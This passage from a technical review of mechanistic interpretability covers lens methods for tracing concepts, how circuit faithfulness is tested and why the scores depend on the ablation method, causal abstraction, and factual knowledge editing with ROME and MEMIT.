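Here norm is the model's final rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The logit lens assumes that concepts already lie in the directions they will have at the final layer. This assumption is reasonable in late layers but often fails in early ones. Suppose the model represents "spider" along one axis at layer 15, and later layers move it to a perpendicular axis, where W_U reads it. The logit lens would then give "spider" a score of zero at layer 15.

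The tuned lens learns a separate A and b for each layer so that the result matches the model's final prediction. It can correct for the change of axis, but because it is trained to predict the final answer, it may miss the intermediate steps.

The Jacobian lens measures causal effects instead. For each layer, researchers calculate how a small change to the stream at that layer would alter the final stream at the same position and later ones. They average this over many positions and about 1,000 prompts to get the matrix J. The average captures what a vector generally makes the model more likely to say, not just its effect in one sentence. In the worked example, 32 matrices contain 537 million numbers, and the CLT has about 280 times as many.

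### The July 2026 workspace study

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper argues that models hold a small set of concepts in a form that many later computations can use, similar to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for conscious thought. It takes no position on whether models have experiences.

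The lens can reveal a step that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the middle layers. The researchers then swapped the vector's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving everything else unchanged, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

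Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the "spider" direction doesn't simply contain some of the answer "8". In an arithmetic problem that required the model to compute 21, then 42, then 49, the three numbers also reached the top of the lens's ranking in that order.

The study uses a different method and provides further evidence for rhyme planning. After a line ending in "night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, which the model ended with "coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. Anthropic researchers carried out both studies, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first, but its different method makes it less likely that the 2025 result came from a quirk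 of the CLT.

The lens misses a great deal, however. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they switch to the next word. The basic version covers only concepts that have a single token. The directions it reads account for no more than 10% of the variation in activations, and some of the rest is important. When the model continued a text with fixed line lengths, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no number appeared in the lens, and changing the lens's number directions had no effect on the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, the numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer. So a concept can disappear from the lens while the model is still using the information.

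Outsiders can check some of this on open models. Neuronpedia hosts lens readings for several of them, and *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face website, includes a small reproduction. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from invited experts, including two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory. Their comments help readers judge the comparison with brains, but they are not a substitute for repeating the experiments on a model of similar size.

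### Whether neurons keep their meaning

If a neuron's output meant the same thing at every layer, researchers could follow concepts without a CLT. Shone and Dunlap's experiments suggest that its meaning stays roughly the same across most of the model. In a compatible result, Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens's word directions were arranged similarly across a long middle block of layers, between a distinct early block and a short final one.

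That comparison would give the same result if all the directions rotated together, so it doesn't show that any one direction stays fixed. The logit lens is a more direct test because it makes no correction for changes between layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that it recovers much of the same structure as the Jacobian lens but is less reliable, particularly in earlier layers. The evidence favours fairly stable meanings from the middle of the model onwards, but the support is much weaker in the first third.

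Even if neurons had stable meanings, repetition would still be a problem. Each neuron belongs to one layer, so a chain like the seven Copenhagen features would involve neurons in several layers, which someone would have to group. It's also unclear whether neurons make graphs as good as those made of features. Neurons did much worse than transcoders in Ameisen and colleagues' tests, but Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits matched those made of SAE features. These results don't settle which unit is better, because the two groups used different tests and Ameisen and colleagues set weaker neurons to zero.

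### The path to 2030

The most promising approach is probably to combine the tools. A lens can show when a concept appears using little compute, and a CLT or neuron graph can then help identify what produced it. The largest missing piece is a way to explain attention without requiring people to read thousands of feature pairs. CLTs that need less compute would help too, but a better reconstruction won't explain why a head attended to one word instead of another.

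The bottleneck would count as resolved if an independent group could follow concepts through a frontier-size model on 200 prompts chosen in advance. For each prompt, the group would state where an intermediate concept forms, which earlier units produce it, and how replacing the concept will change the model's answer. The predictions would have to hold for at least three-quarters of the prompts, including some that depend on attention and some with concepts that no single token names.

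No source cited here forecasts this, so the milestone and the odds are the author's inference. Finding and swapping single-word concepts will probably reach the three-quarters mark well before 2030, since Anthropic already reports 70% on two-step questions, though outsiders would need access to the activations. Researchers will probably not be able to identify the units that produce each concept by 2030. Tracing gave insight on only a quarter of prompts in 2025, and it fails on some ordinary prompts, such as a multiple-choice question.

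## Testing whether a circuit is the one the model uses

Tracing concepts through the layers gives a researcher a candidate circuit for a behaviour. The candidate may leave out parts that matter or include parts that don't. It may also reach the model's answers by a different method. Researchers look for these faults by switching off parts of the model, and the result depends heavily on how they switch them off.

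### The procedure

Take a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a kite to", which a model should complete with "Mary". A test of a circuit for this behaviour has five steps:

1. Choose the behaviour and a metric. The usual metric is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".
2. Choose what replaces the parts that the test removes. It could be zero, the part's average activation over many prompts, or its activation on a counterfactual prompt, such as the same sentence with other names.
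3. Run the circuit alone, with everything outside it replaced.
4. Run the model without the circuit, with only the circuit's parts replaced.
5. Repeat the test on inputs that played no part in finding the circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a public benchmark for circuit methods, keep a private test set with names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

The third step gives the circuit's faithfulness:

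faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Completeness is the same fraction with "model without the circuit" in place of "circuit alone". In Arora and colleagues' convention, a perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, so a low completeness score is good. Minimality means that the circuit contains nothing it doesn't need. Researchers often measure it by the share of the model's connections that the circuit includes. Minimality matters because the whole model, treated as a circuit, would score perfectly on faithfulness and completeness.

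The following numbers are invented. The model and the circuit are the same in both columns, and only the replacement values differ.

| | First ablation method | Second ablation method |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Everything ablated | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Circuit alone | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Faithfulness | 2.8 / 3.3 = 0.85 | 0.9 / 2.5 = 0.36 |

A researcher who used only the first method would report a good circuit, but one who used only the second would probably reject it. If the model without the circuit still scores 2.5 under the first method, completeness is 2.3 / 3.3, or 0.70. The model can therefore do most of the task without the circuit, even though the circuit can also do most of it alone.

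Faithfulness scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another. A score above 1 means that the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when the circuit leaves out parts of the model that work against that answer.

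### How much the score depends on the method

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small for sentences like the one about Mary and John. They reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's score difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods and got scores above 100% and below 0%.

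Ablating only the connections between components gave much higher scores than ablating whole components. Ablating a component changes what every later part receives from it, while ablating a connection changes what only one of those parts receives. Ablating at every token position, instead of only at the positions the circuit specifies, gave lower scores.

The percentage of the model's performance that a circuit recovers even depends on whether the researcher averages the scores before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model scores 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit scores 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the circuit recovers 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that these percentages varied widely between real prompts, so a circuit that matched the model on average failed to match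 it on many individual prompts.

Miller and colleagues also showed that the correct circuit can depend on the kind of ablation used. They studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so they knew its algorithm. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens. Setting it to zero destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. But replacing it with its value from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both prompts, so the circuit can omit it. When they used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tried found it perfectly.

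Results therefore differ between methods partly because the methods test different tasks. Setting components to zero also tests whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while replacing their values with averages from similar sentences tests only how it picks the right name. Researchers should say which task they mean, and can also check whether a finding holds under several methods. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value for a component and repeats its main tests with average activations.

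Statistical tests can help rule out chance, but their conclusions are narrow. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns that rejecting a null hypothesis doesn't show that a set of parts is minimal or unique.

### What the benchmarks found

Mueller and colleagues compared search methods across a range of circuit sizes so that the ranking wouldn't depend on the choice of one size. They had each method produce circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and plotted faithfulness against size. The circuit-model distance is the area between that curve and a perfect score of 1, so 0 is best.

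| Task | Random circuits | Best method for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 0.69–0.75 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Two-digit arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice about colours | 0.68–0.74 | 0.05–0.09 |
| School science, easy | 0.68–0.74 | 0.04–0.11 |
| School science, hard | 0.74 | 0.18 |

The results are clearly better than chance, and they are best on the two tasks that researchers had already studied most. But the largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters, and the distances barely reflect failures in the smallest circuits, which are the ones a person might be able to read. A method could score zero faithfulness for every circuit with less than 1% of the connections and perfect faithfulness for all larger ones, and still get a distance of about 0.01. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) proposes scores that give small circuits more weight.

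A harder test used a small model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known circuit. The best method ranked a true connection above a false one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that a method can find circuits that preserve behaviour very well and still be mediocre at identifying the connections responsible, although this test used a different model from those in the table.

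The benchmark's other measure, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better, even when the circuit outperforms the full model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top score for GPT-2 Small on the names task in the follow-up competition was 2.43, while an exact copy of the model would score about 1. The measure is useful for finding parts that help with a task, but a high score doesn't mean that the circuit explains how the model behaves.

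Three teams entered the circuit part of the competition. One averaged each connection's importance scores from several methods, and another discarded connections whose effect changed sign when it resampled the training prompts. Both improved on some of the earlier results, usually by about 0.01 in circuit-model distance, partly because the easier tasks left little room for improvement. Discarding unstable connections still seems sensible, since an explanation that changes with the sample of prompts is hard to trust.

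### Backup pathways

Suppose two attention heads can each supply the name "Mary", but the second does so only when the first fails. A circuit with just the first head has a faithfulness of 1, yet ablating that head in the full model barely changes the answer because the second takes over. Testing the heads one at a time would also miss the second, since removing it has no effect while the first is working.

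*Slaying the Hydra* therefore measures a circuit's "kill", which is the effect of removing the circuit divided by the effect of removing every candidate part. In the invented example above, removing the circuit lowers the score from 3.5 to 2.5, while removing everything lowers it to 0.2, so kill is 1.0 / 3.3, or 0.30.

To find the backups, a researcher can ablate the main heads and then see which other heads have become important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applies this idea to the names circuit in GPT-2 Small. The method ranked a backup head above other heads 94–97% of the time, compared with 60–75% for ablating heads singly. Those ranges cover four ways of replacing activations, and the method did better with all four. However, it requires knowing the main heads already, and this result comes from a small model whose backups researchers had studied for years.

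### Several circuits that fit equally well

Even when a circuit passes every test above, other circuits may explain the behaviour equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes networks small enough for researchers to list every possible explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without errors, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations.

How much this matters depends on whether the rival circuits reflect different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that varying the input text produced circuits with different connections in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but that the circuits were interchangeable, so they may be partial views of one mechanism. All 75 circuits also beat 100 random sets of connections of the same size, but this may be a weak test because a random set may not contain an unbroken path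 from input to output.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied defensible choices in the analysis instead of the input and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Two careful analysts could therefore give a safety auditor different explanations of the same behaviour. The best protection is probably to choose the analysis in advance and report how many reasonable alternatives agree with it.

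### The same answer by another algorithm

Two programs can both answer "42" to 17 + 25, one by adding the digits and carrying a one, the other by looking the sum up in a table. Running the circuit alone won't show which method a language model uses. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing claims about the model's algorithm. The researcher writes the proposed algorithm as a small causal model and specifies which of the language model's activations correspond to each variable. The researcher then checks whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations.

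An interchange intervention tests whether particular activations in a model hold a variable from the algorithm proposed to explain it. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, the variable is the carry in addition, which is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. If the algorithm uses the carry from 30 + 47 while adding 17 and 25, it answers 32 instead of 42. The researcher then copies the activations thought to hold the carry from the model's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25. If the model also answers 32, that is evidence for the explanation. Interchange accuracy is the share of such pairs on which the model and the algorithm agree.

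For the carry, the best accuracy at any layer was 65% in Llama 3.1 8B and 44% in Gemma 2 2B. The models may add numbers some other way, or the researchers may have looked in the wrong activations. The method did better on easy science questions, where the supervised search matched the variable for the answer's position 84–88% of the time at the best layer.

High interchange accuracy doesn't prove that a model uses the proposed algorithm either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found that several algorithms perfectly matched the same small network, and that one algorithm could match it in several places.

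The group-operations case, the earlier example of successive corrections, shows how such a mistake can go unnoticed in careful work. The networks receive two permutations of five objects and must name the result of applying both. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network turns each permutation into a matrix and multiplies the matrices, but they didn't explain how its neurons do the multiplication. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (preprint, 2023) instead proposes that neurons sort permutations into classes called cosets and use them to rule out wrong answers. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (preprint, 2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that the neurons work with small sets of vectors that each permutation only reorders, such as five evenly spaced points in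 four dimensions. Both earlier accounts had missed this structure. It explained the earlier observations and also why networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix more often than another, since the first needs at least 25 neurons and the second 100.

Interventions had seemed to support the coset account. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that account couldn't be true, and the results still seemed to support it. They therefore used a stricter test, which requires an explanation to yield a proof of the network's accuracy that takes less time than trying every input.

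The proof compares the real network with an idealised one that follows the explanation exactly. If the idealised network scores the right answer 5 points above any other, and those gaps can differ by at most 3 points in the real network, then the real network must also be right on that input. For each of 100 networks, the proof based on the coset account gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0%. The proof based on the new account gave a minimum of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to try every input.

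The third explanation also gave almost no guarantee for roughly half of the networks. Wu and colleagues found that many of these networks didn't fit the explanation, which showed that it was still incomplete. A weak guarantee doesn't refute an explanation, because the proof may be clumsy, but a strong guarantee is much better evidence than a successful intervention.

### The formal paper of September 2026

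Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied a related idea to language models. They tried to bound how much SAEs and transcoders, which researchers often analyze in place of the original model, can differ from it. Such a stand-in passes at a tolerance δ if, for every activation in a chosen region, each number in its output is within δ of the corresponding number in the model's output.

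The guarantee depends on how they define that region. At the input, it includes each word's synonyms and all the points between them, most of which correspond to no real word. At later layers, they build the region around activations from sample sentences, because calculating every activation the input region could produce is still too difficult, so a real paraphrase could fall outside it. They also assume that attention is usually readable as it is, but the failures of circuit tracing give good reason to doubt this.

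In their simplest experiment, they paraphrased sentences and compared the 20 most active features before and after. At the worst layer for GPT-2's SAE, replacing one word with a synonym left only about eight or nine of the 20 in common, and a full rewording left about two. GPT-2's transcoder was more stable, with about 16 in common after a synonym replacement and 11 after a full rewording. In one example, paraphrasing replaced features for growing a pathogen with features for workplace culture, so an auditor relying on them would have let a dangerous request through.

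The formal results are more mixed. In GPT-2, the stand-ins' errors grew in later layers. Retraining an SAE to reduce the worst-case error cut the guaranteed error by about 90% and left fewer active features to read, but only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to survive. Ladner and Althoff attribute this largely to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the one-word substitutions.

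The paper offers a way to certify stand-ins, and it barely addresses circuits that researchers test in the original model. Despite its title, it doesn't prove that mechanistic interpretability is impossible or that finding a circuit is intractable. The paraphrase results matter in practice for anyone who wants to approve or block requests by reading features, but the guarantees don't yet cover that use. At GPT-2's layer 6, the certified region would have to be about five times larger before the layers could be joined into a guarantee for the whole model.

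### Why searching for circuits is expensive

Each part of a transformer can read from every earlier part, so the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of parts. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. By the same count, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 1.6 million. GPT-2 Small alone has 2 to the power of 32,491 possible circuits, a number with 9,781 digits, so nobody can prove that a circuit is the smallest one that works by testing them all.

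Patching one connection at a time is slow because it takes one run of the model per connection per prompt, or about 32 million runs for GPT-2 Small on 1,000 prompts. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate every connection's effect from a few passes per prompt. A more accurate version, which averages the gradient over several points between the original activation and its replacement, did best overall in Mueller and colleagues' comparison and beat exact patching on some tasks. Exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and measuring connections one at a time gives little information about the effect of patching several together.

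The problem is far worse for learned features, because two layers with 65,536 features each have 4.3 billion possible connections between them. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, June 2026) searches for circuits without interventions. Its method records the model's activations on many inputs, then predicts each later unit's activation from those of earlier units, with a penalty that sets most of the predictive weights to zero. The remaining weights form the proposed circuit.

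On 17 tasks with known circuits, the method averaged 3.2 errors per circuit and took 16 seconds, while the improved form of attribution patching averaged 3.0 errors and took 49 seconds. On Gemma 2 9B, it selected features for a classification task in 107 seconds, compared with 908 for an intervention-based method. But the Gemma test ranked features at a single layer, and the only full circuit of features that Yin and colleagues traced was in GPT-2 Small.

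The method reduces the compute needed to assess each connection but not the number of connections, so the total compute still grows with the square of the number of features. It also relies on correlations, and one of its circuits linked words ending in "-self" to hunger and thirst, probably because they appeared together in the data. It seems most useful for producing a shortlist, which researchers would then test by intervention.

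### The path to 2030

The most valuable work is probably on better tests, because better search won't establish which explanation is right. The first priority is models with known circuits, which researchers can use to measure how often a search method is wrong. The existing ones are tiny, but developers could make larger ones by building known mechanisms into them during training, and the weight-sparse models described earlier could supply more natural examples. Researchers could then use interchange interventions to check the proposed algorithm as well as the circuit's components.

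Researchers should also state which inputs each explanation covers and how often it fails on them. If the explanation relies on a stand-in, they should bound the stand-in's error over those inputs or say that they know only its average.

The bottleneck would count as resolved if an independent group confirmed circuits for 20 behaviours in a frontier-size model, with the behaviours and the analysis fixed in advance. Each circuit would need a faithfulness between 0.9 and 1.1 and a completeness below 0.1 under at least three ablation methods. Interchange interventions would have to succeed on 90% of new prompts. The search method used to find the circuits would also have to recover 95% of the connections in test models whose circuits its users hadn't seen.

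No cited source forecasts this, so the thresholds and odds are the author's inference. Researchers will probably meet such a standard by 2030 for narrow tasks in models of a few billion parameters, where the best circuits already preserve behaviour well. They will probably not meet it for twenty behaviours in a frontier model, mainly because backup pathways and rival circuits should multiply as models grow. A guaranteed error bound for a whole frontier model looks very unlikely by then, since nobody has yet produced one for GPT-2.

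## Editing a fact and checking that its consequences follow

A researcher who knew how a model stores the Eiffel Tower's location should be able to change some weights so that the model places the tower in Rome. The edited model should then also place the tower in Italy, leave it out of lists of sights in Paris, and still place the Louvre in Paris. Since 2022, researchers have been able to change the answer to a direct question about the edited fact quite reliably, but getting the rest of the model's knowledge to agree with the new answer is much harder.

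### Finding where the model recalls the fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", it works as follows:

1. Run the model normally and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", so that "Paris" becomes much less likely.
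3. Repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring one saved activation, and measure how much of the probability of "Paris" comes back.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence.

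### Changing one entry in the store

The editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats the MLP's second matrix, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the pattern of neuron activations that "Eiffel Tower" produces. The value Wk is what the MLP adds to the residual stream.

ROME first averages the key over 50 short random texts that end in "Eiffel Tower", which gives k\*. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Rome" without changing what the model says the Eiffel Tower is. Finally it changes the matrix:

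new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is the covariance of the keys, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new W by k\* cancels the fraction and leaves exactly v\*. Of all the changes that achieve this, ROME's disturbs the existing key-value pairs least, measured by squared error.

The update adds the same vector, v\* − Wk\*, for every key, and only the amount varies. With an identity covariance and keys of length 1, the amount is simply the overlap (dot product) between a key and k\*. Suppose that the store has two dimensions and these invented keys:

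| Subject | Key | Overlap with k\* | Share of the edit it receives | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | 1 | All of it | Moves to Rome |
| Louvre | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 | Stays in Paris |
| Paris | (0, 1) | 0 | None | Loses its best-known tower |

The entry for the Louvre moves 60% of the way to Rome, which is a side effect. The entry for Paris doesn't move at all, so the model still completes "The best-known tower in Paris is the" with "Eiffel Tower", which is now false. The formula depends only on the overlap between keys, and that overlap doesn't determine which facts follow logically from the edit. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) similarly traces unwanted side effects mainly to correlations in the model's latent space.

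ROME's key also depends on the subject, not the question. "Who designed the Eiffel Tower?" produces much the same key as the question about its location, so most of the edit applies to it too. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) measured this kind of damage in GPT-2 XL with MEMIT, ROME's successor. On a test of whether the subject's other facts survive, the model's score fell from 100 to 61.3. An editor that also accounts for the relation scored 79.3 but protected other subjects less well than MEMIT did.

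### From one fact to thousands

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed from ROME, inserts many facts at once:

change to W = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, R is the difference between the new values and the matrix's current outputs for those keys, and C₀ represents the keys already in use. ROME makes the matrix return the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT balances storing the new facts against preserving the old ones. With one unit key and C₀ equal to the identity, the matrix's output for the Eiffel Tower would move only halfway to the new value. The researcher can make C₀ smaller to favour the new facts.

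MEMIT also spreads the edits over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. It first calculates what the residual stream at layer 8 should contain for each fact. Starting at layer 3, it then divides the remaining difference between the stream's current and target values at layer 8 equally among the layers it has yet to edit. It edits one layer to supply its share, then recalculates the activations before moving to the next.

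After 10,000 edits to GPT-J in one batch, the new answer was more likely than the old one for 98.9% of the facts and 88.6% of paraphrases. On neighbouring facts, the model gave the right answer the higher probability 73.7% of the time, down from 83.5% before editing. The combined score was 85.8, compared with 50.3 for applying ROME 10,000 times. These scores only compare the probabilities of two answers, so an edit can count as successful even if the model never writes the new answer.

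### What a full test includes

A complete test of the Eiffel Tower edit has six parts:

1. The fact. Ask where the tower is and let the model write its own answer.
2. Paraphrases, such as "Which city would I visit to climb the Eiffel Tower?"
3. Neighbouring facts, such as the location of the Louvre, and other facts about the tower, such as its designer.
4. Consequences that take several steps, such as the language spoken in the city where the tower stands.
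5. General ability, using ordinary tests of reasoning and writing before and after the edit.
6. Many edits in sequence, with the earlier tests repeated, since people who maintain a model have to correct it again and again.

Most early studies covered the first three parts, often in an easier form.

### How often the consequences follow

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests consequences within two steps of an edit. It has 4,000 edits and six kinds of check, including logical implications, combinations with other facts, and whether unrelated facts about the subject survive. The scores counted only edits that worked and questions the model could answer beforehand. Even so, the editing methods' average scores ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the set of edits.

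The averages include some easy checks, such as whether an edit carried over to another name for the same subject, which it nearly always did. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, only about 27% of logical implications were correct, and only 38% of the unrelated facts about the subject survived. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on the implications of randomly chosen facts but only 5.5% on those of facts about well-known people and things, perhaps because a famous subject has more related facts to update.

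Cohen and colleagues also examined a sample of ROME's failures on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The model gave its old answer in 20.5% of them, avoided answering in 45%, and gave a wrong object or unrelated text in 34.5%. The unchanged entry for Paris in the worked example therefore represents a minority of real failures, since the edit more often disturbs the related knowledge without correcting it.

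Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested longer chains. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, for example, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. Their questions take two to four steps, and a model gets credit if it answers any one of three phrasings correctly. These are the percentages for GPT-J:

| | Recalls an edited fact | Recalls every fact in the chain | Answers the full question | Answers when prompted to reason in steps |
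|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After MEMIT's edits, the model could nearly always recall each fact in the chain separately but could rarely combine them. It did better when it wrote out the steps, especially after ROME's edits, probably because each intermediate answer was then in the text and the model could look up the next fact in the usual way.

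Timing may explain part of the failure. ROME usually edits GPT-J at layer 6, and the edit acts while the model processes the words "Eiffel Tower". If the question instead says "Gustave Eiffel's most famous tower", the model may not identify the tower until after layer 6, when the edit can no longer help. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) describes a way to investigate this. It separates 240 questions that use the edited fact in the first step from 359 that use it in the second, and varies the edited layer and the number of redundant edits.

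### Testing edits under realistic conditions

The high success rates for the edited fact itself also depend on lenient tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used editing methods to correct models' wrong answers to questions, then let the edited models answer freely. On Llama 2 7B, six methods had an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% on the usual tests.

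Much of the difference came from teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct answer's earlier tokens while the model predicts the later ones. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with a different name, the test still supplies "Horacio" and gives partial credit if the model then predicts "Coppola". The older tests also cut the output to the length of the right answer, which hid any errors that followed.

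The 38.5% average understates the best methods because two of the six scored only 1.2% and 21.6%. The other four averaged 52%. ROME scored 58.5%, slightly below a form of fine-tuning at 61.1%, but it reached 69.1% on Llama 3 8B. These are useful gains on questions the models had previously got wrong, but they are far below ROME's near-perfect results in the usual tests.

Repeated editing did worse, with average success falling to about 10% after 1,000 sequential edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already found that neighbouring facts deteriorated steadily as MEMIT made more edits to GPT-J, although MEMIT lost just over a third as many earlier edits as ROME did. MEMIT's good result on a batch of 10,000 edits therefore doesn't show that it can maintain a model over months of corrections.

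Researchers are still finding problems with the tests. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) reports that an unedited Llama 3 8B scored from 0% to 97.6% on tests of facts that an edit should leave unchanged, depending on the measure and the part of the dataset. A low score after an edit is therefore hard to interpret without the score from before it.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies RippleEdits to models that fill in masked words instead of always writing from left to right. Depending on the condition, 18 to 99 of the 100 edits passed the first check, and the consequence scores include only those edits. If 18 edits pass and 80% of their consequences follow, the method has produced about 14% of the intended results. Studies should also report this overall figure.

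### Locating a fact doesn't show where to edit it

ROME and MEMIT are based on the assumption that the place where a model recalls a fact is a good place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew by tracing each fact, editing it at various layers, and comparing the results.

At ROME's default layer, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Hase and colleagues then tried tasks closer to what tracing measures, such as erasing facts and strengthening them, but tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in success.

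However, ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation was probably between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they tested paraphrases and neighbouring facts, another model, and other editing methods, so this objection weakens the 94.7% figure more than the overall conclusion.

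Defenders of tracing can cite Meng and colleagues' ROME study, where edits worked best on average in the middle layers and at the last token of the subject, roughly the location that tracing had identified. Tracing can identify a good region for facts in general without identifying the best layer for a particular fact, so the two findings are compatible. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to reveal the importance of that token and of the MLPs. They suggest that tracing shows which activations carry a fact but not where best to edit it, because an edit at another layer can override what those activations carry. The earlier finding that models recall facts through several neuron paths also makes a single storage site less plausible.

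A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found where a model stores a fact. Hase and colleagues didn't test whether an edit's consequences follow, so the location of the edit may still affect them, as the timing problem suggests.

### Protecting what should stay the same

Newer methods change the update so that it does less damage. AlphaEdit (2025) removes the part of an update that would act on a sample of keys the researcher wants to preserve. CrispEdit (2026) protects general ability more directly by restricting the update to directions that barely affect the model's performance on other text. Barez and colleagues report that the two methods have largely reduced side effects and made edits more effective.

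In the worked example, ROME's original update multiplies each key by (1, 0). To protect the Louvre, the researcher can use (1, −0.75) instead. The Eiffel Tower still receives the whole edit, and the Louvre receives 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. But Paris now receives −0.75 of the edit, because an update in two dimensions can't change the Eiffel Tower and protect both the Louvre and Paris. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so an update can avoid many more keys.

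None of this updates the model's stored information about Paris to remove the tower. If the key for Paris is among the protected ones, the method will preserve the outdated fact. Fewer side effects and more successful edits are improvements, but they aren't evidence that the edit's consequences follow, and the protection step does nothing to make them follow.

### Other ways to supply the fact

Circuit-aware editing is meant to put the new fact where the model's reasoning will use it. Yunzhi Yao and colleagues introduced one such method, CaKE, in 2025. It uses circuit analysis to choose training examples in which the new fact is one step in a longer answer. They reported better results on MQuAKE than earlier editors. The method addresses the timing problem directly, but someone has to choose examples that represent the kinds of reasoning the model will need.

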